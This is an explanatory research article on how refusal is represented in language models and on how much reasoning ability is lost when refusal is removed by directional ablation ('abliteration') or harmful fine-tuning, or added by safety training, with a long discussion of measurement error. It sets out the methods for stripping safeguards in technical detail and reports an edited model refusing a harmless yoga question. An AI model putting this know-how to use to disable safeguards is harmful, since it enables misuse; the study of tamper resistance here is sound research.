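# How Much Reasoning Ability Do Refusal-Removal and Safety-Tuning Edits Cost?

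## What is refusal inside a language model, and how is it added or removed?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. To turn the model into a chat assistant, companies train it further to follow most instructions and refuse others. If a user asks for help with a fraud, for example, the reply begins with an apology. Refusal depends on the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) as the ability to do algebra or write code, so a change aimed at refusal can also affect those abilities.

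### Activations, layers and the residual stream

As a language model processes its input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave what has become the usual picture of how those layers pass information along. Each token has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Apart from some rescaling, the vector changes in no other way, so at any depth it equals the starting code plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all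 the later ones unless one of them cancels it.

A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and much interpretability research (the study of what models compute internally) is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The dot product of the activation and the direction, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how strongly the concept is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this "linear representation hypothesis", in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which only some do. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, but the strong one has well-documented counterexamples.

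### Finding the refusal direction

Refusal looks like one of the concepts that do have a direction, and finding it takes only averaging. Run the model on a batch of requests that it refuses, record the residual stream, and take the mean. Do the same for a batch that it answers. Then subtract:

d = (mean activation on refused requests) − (mean activation on answered requests)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels out whatever the two batches share, such as being in English or being phrased as instructions. The remaining vector points from answering towards refusing. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and dividing by that length gives r, a vector of length one in the same direction.

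Researchers sort the requests in different ways. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which most later work follows, compares harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that the model refused with requests that it did not. The two sortings nearly coincide for an ordinary chat model, which refuses almost everything on a list of plainly harmful requests. But they support different conclusions. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests might track harmfulness, with refusal following from it, and Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions could stand for "harm" or "danger".

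A difference between two averages is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened on the activations to test whether the direction causes refusal. They used 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and typically answered 100 harmless ones. Deleting the direction from the activations made the models refuse fewer harmful requests and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

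That is good evidence that the direction has a causal effect on refusal, and the result held both for models trained on preferences and for models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The size of the effect varied, however. On one standard set of harmful requests, with the models in their default configuration, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers about 80% of the time and the edited Llama 2 models less than a quarter of the time. Changing refusal through one direction also doesn't show that the direction is the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal specifically, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that more than one direction is involved.

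### Directional ablation

The deletion itself is one line of algebra. Let x be an activation and r the refusal direction, with length one. Directional ablation replaces x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how much of the refusal direction r is in the activation x. Multiplying r by that amount gives the part of x that lies along r, and subtracting that part from x removes the refusal direction from the activation.

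In two dimensions, if r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (2, 1), then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The part to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). This x′ has no component along r, because r·x′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The same example shows how a side effect could arise. Suppose that a later layer uses the first entry of the vector for something unrelated to refusal, such as keeping track of a running total. That entry was 2 and is now 0.8, so the total is wrong. Suppose instead that the layer reads along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. That reading was 1 before the edit and is still 1 after it. In general, for a layer that reads along some direction s,

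s·x′ = s·x − (s·r)(r·x)

so the disturbance is the overlap between s and r, multiplied by the amount of r that was present. Where what carries refusal overlaps with what carries another ability in this way, the two are entangled.

Arditi and colleagues found that most benchmark scores barely moved after they removed a single direction, r. Removing one direction would disturb little if the model's directions were random, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. But the directions in a trained model are not random, and the edit also applies to harmless requests. On a geometry problem, for example, it sets the component along r to zero, though that component may normally have a different value.

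Anyone who has the weights can make the change permanent. Layers add to the residual stream through weight matrices, and applying the same projection to those matrices leaves the model unable to write anything along r. Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations as the model runs. A fairly small part of the network may do most of the writing along r. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that steering the outputs of a subset of components reproduces the effect of steering the whole stream. The weight edit is called "abliteration", from ablation and obliteration. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, uses the word for removing a model's capacity to refuse by any method, and warns that the stripped models can perform measurably worse.

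### Harmful fine-tuning

The older way to remove refusal is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples and adjusts its weights to make the example answers more probable. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples show a model complying with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 such examples largely removed the safety behaviour of a Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train that behaviour. The models also complied with harmful requests that were not among the examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusal too, but to a lesser extent.

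A formula specifies exactly what ablation removes, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way makes the training examples more probable, so its other effects have to be measured. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes fine-tuning attacks as stealthy because the model stays competent at ordinary tasks, and a provider who checks only those tasks will not notice the change.

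### Safety training

Developers usually combine several methods to train a model to refuse. The simplest is supervised training, in which they collect requests paired with good replies, including refusals, and train the model to reproduce the replies. In preference training, a person or another model marks which of two replies is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines preference comparisons with reinforcement learning, because its grader is a model trained on human comparisons. In 2023, Qi and colleagues listed RLHF and supervised instruction tuning as the two most common techniques.

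All of these methods can work without showing the model the rules. A developer may use a detailed safety policy only to decide which replies count as good, so the model has to infer the policy from many labelled examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the model on the text of the policy. It starts from a model trained only to be helpful. The developers give that model a request and the relevant part of the policy, then collect the reasoning and replies it writes. They remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining requests, reasoning and replies, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown it. A round of reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that can see the policy. OpenAI used this method on its o-series models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026)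 studies a version in which a stronger model writes the reasoning and a weaker one learns from it.

This last method trains on the reasoning text itself, which matters for whether the model loses reasoning ability. The model now applies the safety policy through the same written reasoning it uses to solve mathematics problems.

### Chat models and reasoning models

That method assumes a model that reasons before it replies. An ordinary chat model begins its answer with the first token after the request, so whether it refuses depends on its activations at the boundary between the two. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often a long one, and then the answer. OpenAI's system card for its o1 models describes training them to reason this way with reinforcement learning. Smaller models often learn to do this by distillation, which means fine-tuning on text that a larger reasoning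 model has written.

Refusal in a reasoning model could therefore take shape before, during or after the chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this on four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five final answers from each chain, then scored every answer for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied much less among answers from the same chain than among all the answers to a prompt, so the outcome was not fixed before the reasoning began. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the chain almost entirely determined whether the model refused.

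For prompts where the chain clearly drove the result, they then looked at how early in the chain the result became predictable. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was often predictable after the first sentence, and opening sentences that meant almost the same thing could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, it became predictable more gradually. OpenAI gave GPT-OSS-20B explicit safety training by deliberative alignment, whereas the distilled model has no documented safety training of its own and may have learned to refuse from DeepSeek-R1's text. So reasoning models don't all refuse in the same way, and a result from one may not hold for another. Results from chat models may not fully hold for reasoning models either. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that directional ablation still increases harmful compliance in reasoning models, but less reliably than in chat models.

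### Why the cost matters

Measuring how refusal edits affect reasoning means comparing a model's reasoning accuracy before and after each of three changes: deleting the refusal direction, harmful fine-tuning, and safety training. The first two measure the accuracy lost by removing refusal, while any loss from safety training is called a safety tax.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have an interest in how much reasoning ability is lost both by adding refusal and by removing it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can modify these models however they like and that nobody can recall the copies. They argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make tampering onerous. One way to do that would be to make a model lose much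 of its reasoning ability when someone removes refusal. *Guardrails Under Test* counts refusal that nobody can remove without wrecking the model "among the most valuable unsolved problems" in AI safety. The loss from adding refusal, known as the safety tax, affects every user of the released model, including the great majority who never ask for anything harmful.

People who assess misuse risk need to know whether removing refusal also reduces a model's ability. A model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it, even if it could answer it correctly. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this happened to OpenAI's gpt-oss on a biology test, so they also tested a version trained to hardly ever refuse. This approach is sound only if removing refusal doesn't reduce ability, since testing a damaged version would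 make the original look safer than it is. They report that their version kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For interpretability researchers, the effect of these edits on reasoning is evidence about how models are built. If an edit removes refusal and changes nothing else, the model probably computed refusal separately from its other abilities. If reasoning gets worse, the edit may have removed more than refusal, or refusal and reasoning may share some mechanisms. A drop in a benchmark score is compatible with either explanation.

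## How is a loss of reasoning ability measured, and what can be mistaken for one?

Researchers usually measure reasoning ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly, and the loss from an edit is the score before the edit minus the score after it. But other things also lower scores, and reasoning can get worse without lowering them.

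### The benchmarks

The six benchmarks that matter most here require very different amounts of reasoning. MMLU requires the least, since many of its questions can be answered by remembering a single fact. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it as a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, with questions that students collected from free online sources.

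GSM8K is a set of school word problems that people wrote for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the steps, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

MATH-500 has 500 competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. *SPOT* (2026), a paper on more efficient reasoning, notes that these problems typically need longer derivations than those in GSM8K. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder still. Each year's set has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing adds almost nothing to a score.

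GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, drawn from a larger set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified only if two experts both got it right and most skilled non-experts got it wrong. On the larger set, the non-experts scored 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted use of the web. Random guessing scores 25%, which narrows the useful range of scores. A model that falls from 40% to 30% drops from 15 points above guessing to 5.

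The last of the six, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), covers reasoning outside mathematics and science. Its 23 tasks include keeping track of dancers through a long series of partner swaps. Many tasks require a long chain of dependent steps, and some surround the relevant facts with distracting text. The researchers kept making each task harder until two Google models both scored below 70%. In early 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, using an average that gives extra weight to the tasks a model does worst on.

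Several of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest level seen and too close together to tell apart statistically. On MATH-500, the top five models in the paper, all from 2025, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. Frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several developers no longer report it. GPQA Diamond lasted longer, but Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now lists it as a legacy evaluation in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, along with MATH-500 and AIME 2025.

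When a model scores near the maximum on a benchmark, an edit could reduce its ability without changing its score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides evidence that models with equal scores can differ in ability. The researchers kept only correct solutions to easy questions, so that accuracy could not distinguish the models. They then had a language model compare the solutions in pairs. Those comparisons predicted ability on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the scores, but the method failed in some subjects and periods.

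Many studies of refusal edits use small open models, whose scores have more room to fall on the older tests but little room on the hardest ones. In *ReSyn* (2026), an ordinary instruction-tuned model of about 7 billion parameters did worse on BIG-Bench Extra Hard than a rule that always gives each task's most common answer. If a model scores that low before an edit, the test can't detect damage from the edit.

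Memorisation could also hide a loss of reasoning ability, because a model might still recall an answer after an edit has damaged its ability to work it out. Akhtar and colleagues list MATH-500 as contaminated, meaning that test questions have leaked into training data.

### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so every score comes with sampling error. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

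SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,319) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, which is roughly 2.5 points either way.

A comparison of two models has two such errors. If someone ran the models separately and published only the scores, the standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.26²) = 1.8 points, and the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or 3.5 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The same calculation for the other tests, again at a score of 70%, gives:

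| Test | Questions | Standard error (points) | Gap needed between two separate runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 4,520 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 8.4 | 23 |

(The MMLU question count comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).) The most precise test in the table requires the least reasoning. On AIME, one question is worth 3.3 points, and two models have to differ by about seven questions for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Studies of safety training report AIME scores, so this imprecision limits what their results can show.

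The thresholds also mean that a finding of "no significant loss" doesn't rule out a real loss. An edit that truly lowers the GSM8K score by 3.5 points would cross the 3.5-point threshold only about half the time. A loss has to be about 5 points to be detected four times out of five with separate runs.

Much of this error goes away when both models answer the same questions and the researcher compares them question by question. Suppose that on GSM8K the original model gets 923 questions right and the edited one 897, a fall of 2 points. Treated as separate runs, the scores are well within chance of each other. But suppose the answers show that the edited model lost 60 questions the original had got right and gained 34 that it had got wrong. The other 1,225 questions came out the same for both and say nothing about the edit. The standard error of the difference now depends almost entirely on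 the 94 questions that changed:

SE ≈ √94/1,319 = 0.0074

That is about 0.7 points, so the 2-point fall is 2.7 standard errors from zero and probably real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the paired comparison a "free" reduction in error because it needs no extra data. He calculates that it cuts the variance by a third when two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5. An edited model is very similar to its original, so their scores should usually be more closely correlated than that and the reduction larger.

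Random token sampling adds another kind of noise, since the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions and a paired comparison, the smallest loss that a study would detect four times out of five falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Each additional repeat helps less, because repeats don't reduce the noise that comes from which questions are on the test. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) to remove the randomness, since that changes the behaviour under study.

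### KL divergence and perplexity

Some studies skip the questions and measure how much the edit changed the model's predictions. KL divergence compares the original model's next-token probabilities, P, with the edited model's, Q:

KL = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token)/Q(token))

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Researchers average it over many positions in a text. They usually choose a harmless text, because the edit is supposed to change the response to harmful requests.

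KL divergence doesn't weight changes in probability by how much they affect the answer. Suppose the original model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.037, yet "7" is still the more likely answer in both models. Now suppose a solution has 200 steps, and the chance of a slip at each step rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The divergence per step is only 0.0024, about a fifteenth as much. But if one slip ruins the solution, the share of correct solutions falls from 0.999²⁰⁰ = 82% to 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37%. Real models correct some of their slips, so the true fall would be smaller, but a low average divergence is still weak evidence that a model can reason through long chains of thought as well as before. In at least one known case, among edited chat models, KL divergence failed to predict lost accuracy. Computing the divergence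 only at the start of the reply is even less informative, because it leaves out the reasoning.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. Researchers can compute an edited model's perplexity on ordinary human text, where a rise suggests general damage. They can also compute a second model's perplexity on the edited model's output, where a high value suggests that the output is incoherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, an old and small model, to compute the perplexity of edited models' output.

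Neither version measures whether the text is correct. The incorrect "17 × 6 = 112" is as fluent as the correct "17 × 6 = 102". A chain of thought that gets stuck repeating one sentence can even have very low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict.

### When the score falls but the reasoning hasn't

Because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, safety training that makes a model refuse harmless chemistry questions lowers its chemistry score, even if the model could still answer them. Scoring refusals this way can also hide a loss of ability caused by removing refusals. If a model refuses 4% of the questions on a test, and an edit makes it answer all of those correctly but miss another 4% that it used to get right, its score stays the same. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers reveals both problems. Researchers also measure needless refusal directly with XSTest, a set of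 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

Evaluators limit how many tokens a reasoning model can write, and a chain of thought that hits the limit before reaching an answer scores zero. If an edit makes chains longer, more of them hit the limit, and accuracy falls even if every step is as good as before. A larger limit would recover those answers. It wouldn't fix a model that loops forever, which is a real defect but a different one from making more mistakes. Accuracy alone can't separate these cases, so a study has to report how many answers were unfinished and ideally rerun them with a larger limit.

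The answer also has to be in a form that the scoring program can recognise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted answers with text-matching rules, and they concede that slight differences in format may have led them to underestimate some models. This seems to have happened on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. An unmodified Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 19.3%, though guessing would score about 25%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation over 389 questions, and many answers were probably not in the required single-letter form. After fine-tuning on ARC, the model scored 68.6%. Some of that gain must come from better science and some from learning to write one letter, but the scores alone don't show how much comes from each. A refusal edit that changes how a model phrases its answers could likewise lower its score without reducing its reasoning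 ability.

### When the score holds but the test was too narrow

Researchers can score a multiple-choice test without letting the model write any reasoning. They compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and take the most likely letter as its answer. This is fast, and the answer is always in the right format. But because the model never writes a chain of thought, an edit that ruins long chains of thought could leave the score unchanged.

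Letter-only scoring also interferes with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested two models of about 8 billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen, on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Each model was given every question twice, once with the answer options and once without. Both models almost always chose a letter when told to, even on questions they mostly refused in open-ended form. Their accuracy on those questions was about the same as on the rest.

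The cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that the Llama model usually refused, adding the instruction cut the probability of the token that opens most of its refusals from about 0.5 to 0.05. Showing the options without the instruction left much of the refusal in place. When the researchers disabled the ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter, the refusal token's probability rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed little. So in Llama, picking a letter seems to compete with refusal, although only part of the refusal came back. The result did not repeat in Qwen.

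The same study found that deleting the refusal direction left the Llama model's letter choices almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that the edit spares other abilities, because there was very little of the direction to delete. In the letter-only format, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction (the share of an activation's length that lies along it) was about 0.035, compared with 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. Deleting such a small component would change little even if refusal were closely entangled with other abilities. A steady MMLU score under letter-only scoring is weak evidence for the same reason, and also because the model did no written reasoning.

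### When the safety score is wrong

Evaluating a refusal-removal edit requires measuring both the reasoning lost and the refusal removed, and the second is also easy to mismeasure. Studies usually have another language model judge whether each reply to a harmful request is unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that these judges can mistake incoherence for harm. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless data, including ARC, where the correct reply is one letter. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter. These replies were no help in doing anything harmful, but the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of them unsafe. After training on ARC, the most accurate version of one Qwen model had a harmful score of 36%, up from 7%.

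Fine-tuning had mostly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, but someone relying on this figure alone would conclude that it had removed the model's safeguards. This error is a particular problem for studies of refusal edits, because a badly damaged model could look like one whose refusals had been successfully removed. The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety, which would catch such incoherence.

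### The controls a sound study needs

The basic control is the unedited model, run by the same people with the same prompts, token limit, sampling temperature and scoring program. A developer's published score is a poor substitute because any of these settings may have been different, and because developers usually don't publish the model's answers to individual questions, which a paired comparison requires.

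A second control makes an edit of equal size in a random direction. If this reduces reasoning ability as much as deleting the refusal direction does, the loss comes from disturbing the model at all and isn't specific to refusal. The random edit has to be scaled up to match, because deleting a random direction from a vector with 4,096 entries, the width of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's residual stream, typically removes only about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of its length. In the forced-letter study, the refusal direction made up about 34% of the length on harmful prompts and about 3% on harmless ones. Without scaling, deleting the refusal direction could reduce reasoning ability more simply because it is the larger edit. The two edits should be matched in size on the reasoning questions, since that is where the study measures the loss.

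For fine-tuning, the equivalent is the same amount of training on harmless examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, went further and trained a model on its own answers, so that it went through the whole procedure but saw little new content. Its safety changed far less than after training on answers written by people, which suggests that the new content caused most of the damage. The same design would work for measuring a loss of reasoning ability.

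The remaining control is to compare edits that remove equal amounts of refusal, because an edit that removes little refusal will usually do little damage to reasoning. Arditi and colleagues' ablation led to harmful answers far more often in Qwen models than in Llama 2, so if both families lost the same amount of reasoning ability, Llama 2 would have lost more relative to the refusal removed. The fairest approach is to apply each edit at several strengths and compare the reasoning lost at the same rate of harmful answers.

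The safety of a fine-tuned model needs repeated measurement. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on identical data, changing only the random seed, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The result also depends on the test questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one fine-tuned Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

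## What does deleting the refusal direction cost ordinary chat models?

Most ordinary chat models lose about a percentage point or less on standard tests when researchers delete the refusal direction. A few have lost far more, including one that lost over a quarter of its score on school mathematics. The usual check for such damage did not identify these models.

### The first before-and-after scores

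The view that the edit is nearly free goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who ran the same benchmarks on all 13 of their chat models before and after deleting the direction from the weights. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 43.1 → 43.0 | 38.7 → 37.6 | 30.0 → 29.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 65.9 → 66.1 | 61.3 → 60.3 | 60.3 → 59.3 |
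| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 57.4 → 56.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 36.9 → 36.8 | 43.3 → 43.0 | 11.1 → 10.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 → 46.8 | 53.7 → 53.0 | 23.1 → 22.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.6 → 53.6 | 60.3 → 60.4 | 35.6 → 35.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 |
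| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 62.4 → 62.3 | 75.9 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 0.5 points on MMLU, 0.3 on ARC and 0.8 on GSM8K after the refusal direction was deleted. Nearly all the individual differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but scores fell in 28 comparisons, rose in 10 and didn't change in one. The edit therefore probably causes a small real loss, which tests of this size can't detect in a single model.

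Qwen 7B is the clear exception. Its GSM8K score fell by 6.3 points, a 13% drop. That is more than three standard errors, even if the scores before and after are treated as separate runs. Its MMLU score also fell by 2 points. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and nothing on GSM8K. Arditi and colleagues point out both exceptions, but the table in their main text shows only the largest model of each family. Those five models gained an average of 0.3 points on GSM8K. The eight smaller models, reported in an appendix, lost an average of 1.5 points, or 0.8 without Qwen 7B.

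For each model, the researchers computed many candidate directions and rejected any whose deletion noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, so deleting a less carefully chosen direction could lower scores more. They gave the test questions as plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's, so an edited model might do better or worse in an actual chat. Outside reasoning, every model's score fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

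The damage depends on how the edit changes the activations as well as which direction it uses. Instead of deleting the refusal component at every layer, one can subtract a fixed amount of the refusal direction at a single layer, for every token. On Llama 3 8B, both methods cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Arditi and colleagues then had the unedited model answer harmless instructions and measured how well each edited version predicted those answers. Deletion raised the logarithm of perplexity from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. They attribute the difference to harmless prompts having little of the refusal direction. Setting that component to zero moves their activations only slightly, whereas subtracting a fixed amount pushes them far outside their normal range.

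### A comparison with random directions

The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested six later models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They scored each model on 1,000 MMLU questions in three states: unedited, with the refusal direction deleted, and with a random direction deleted.

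Deleting the refusal direction changed five of the six scores by 0.7 points or less, and four of those five rose. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, compared with 74.8% after a random direction was deleted. With 1,000 questions, two separate runs at this level have to differ by almost 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A paired comparison could be more sensitive. Qwen3-32B got a net 21 fewer questions right, which would be statistically significant if fewer than about 115 answers in total had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, but the totals aren't enough to work out that number.

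This is good evidence that the edit doesn't erase stored knowledge, but weak evidence about reasoning, because the models could write at most four tokens and the scoring program took the first letter from A to D as the answer. The random-direction control is also milder than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the random edit up to match the size of the refusal-direction edit.

The edit also removed more refusal from some models than from others. In Gemma-3-12B, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by 10.6 percentage points, the smallest rise among the seven models for which Nguyen and colleagues report it. Its MMLU score stayed the same, but the edit had removed little of its refusal.

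### A large loss in one model

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found a much larger loss. He compared implementations of two types. An optimisation-based implementation tries many versions of the edit and keeps one that combines few refusals with a low KL divergence. A single-pass implementation computes the direction and removes it once. Three models had scores for the unedited version and for all three of the implementations he benchmarked. Their GSM8K scores, in per cent, were:

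| Model | Unedited | Optimised edit | First single-pass edit | Second single-pass edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |

The optimised edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score by 18.8 points, about ten standard errors, which is too large a drop to be sampling noise. The two single-pass edits changed the same model's score by no more than chance could explain. Under the optimised edit, DeepSeek-7B lost 4.5 points, slightly more than the 3.8 that chance could plausibly produce between separate runs, and Mistral-7B lost 0.2.

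Young's main conclusions are that single-pass implementations preserve ability better and that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to the edit. The first conclusion is based on average GSM8K losses of 7.8 points for the optimised edits and 0.1 and 0.3 points for the single-pass ones. Yi-1.5-9B alone accounts for four-fifths of the 7.8-point average loss.

A more serious problem is that Young measured remaining refusals only for the optimised edits. Out of 100 harmful requests, the edited DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B still refused 16 each, and Yi-1.5-9B refused 25. If the single-pass edits left most refusals in place, they kept the mathematics score by doing less, and we can't tell from the comparison which type of edit is more precise. Young lists the lack of matched refusal rates as a limitation.

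Even the counts for the optimised edits are rough, because they come from a program that searched replies for words such as "sorry" and "illegal". Young checked this method on 900 replies from edited versions of six models. The word search counted 72% of the replies as answers, while a trained classifier counted 96%. Most of the disagreements were over replies that gave a disclaimer and then answered.

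Each edited model also came from a single search, and the results of such searches vary. Young (2026) later repeated ten searches on two small Qwen models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, changing little besides the random seed. The share of harmful requests that the resulting models refused changed by 9.4 points in the median case and by 25.2 in the largest. He didn't report how much their mathematics scores varied, but a second search on Yi-1.5-9B could well have produced a different edit and a different loss, so the 18.8-point loss may not be typical of the implementation that produced it.

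Some of the loss could also come from how the benchmarks were run and scored. The GSM8K scoring program accepted an answer only in one exact format, so an edit that changed how Yi-1.5-9B ends its solutions would have lowered the score even if the arithmetic was right. Young also rounded the models' weights to 8 bits to save memory, which might hurt an edited model more than an unedited one. Rounding is unlikely to explain the loss, though, because the single-pass versions were rounded the same way and kept their scores.

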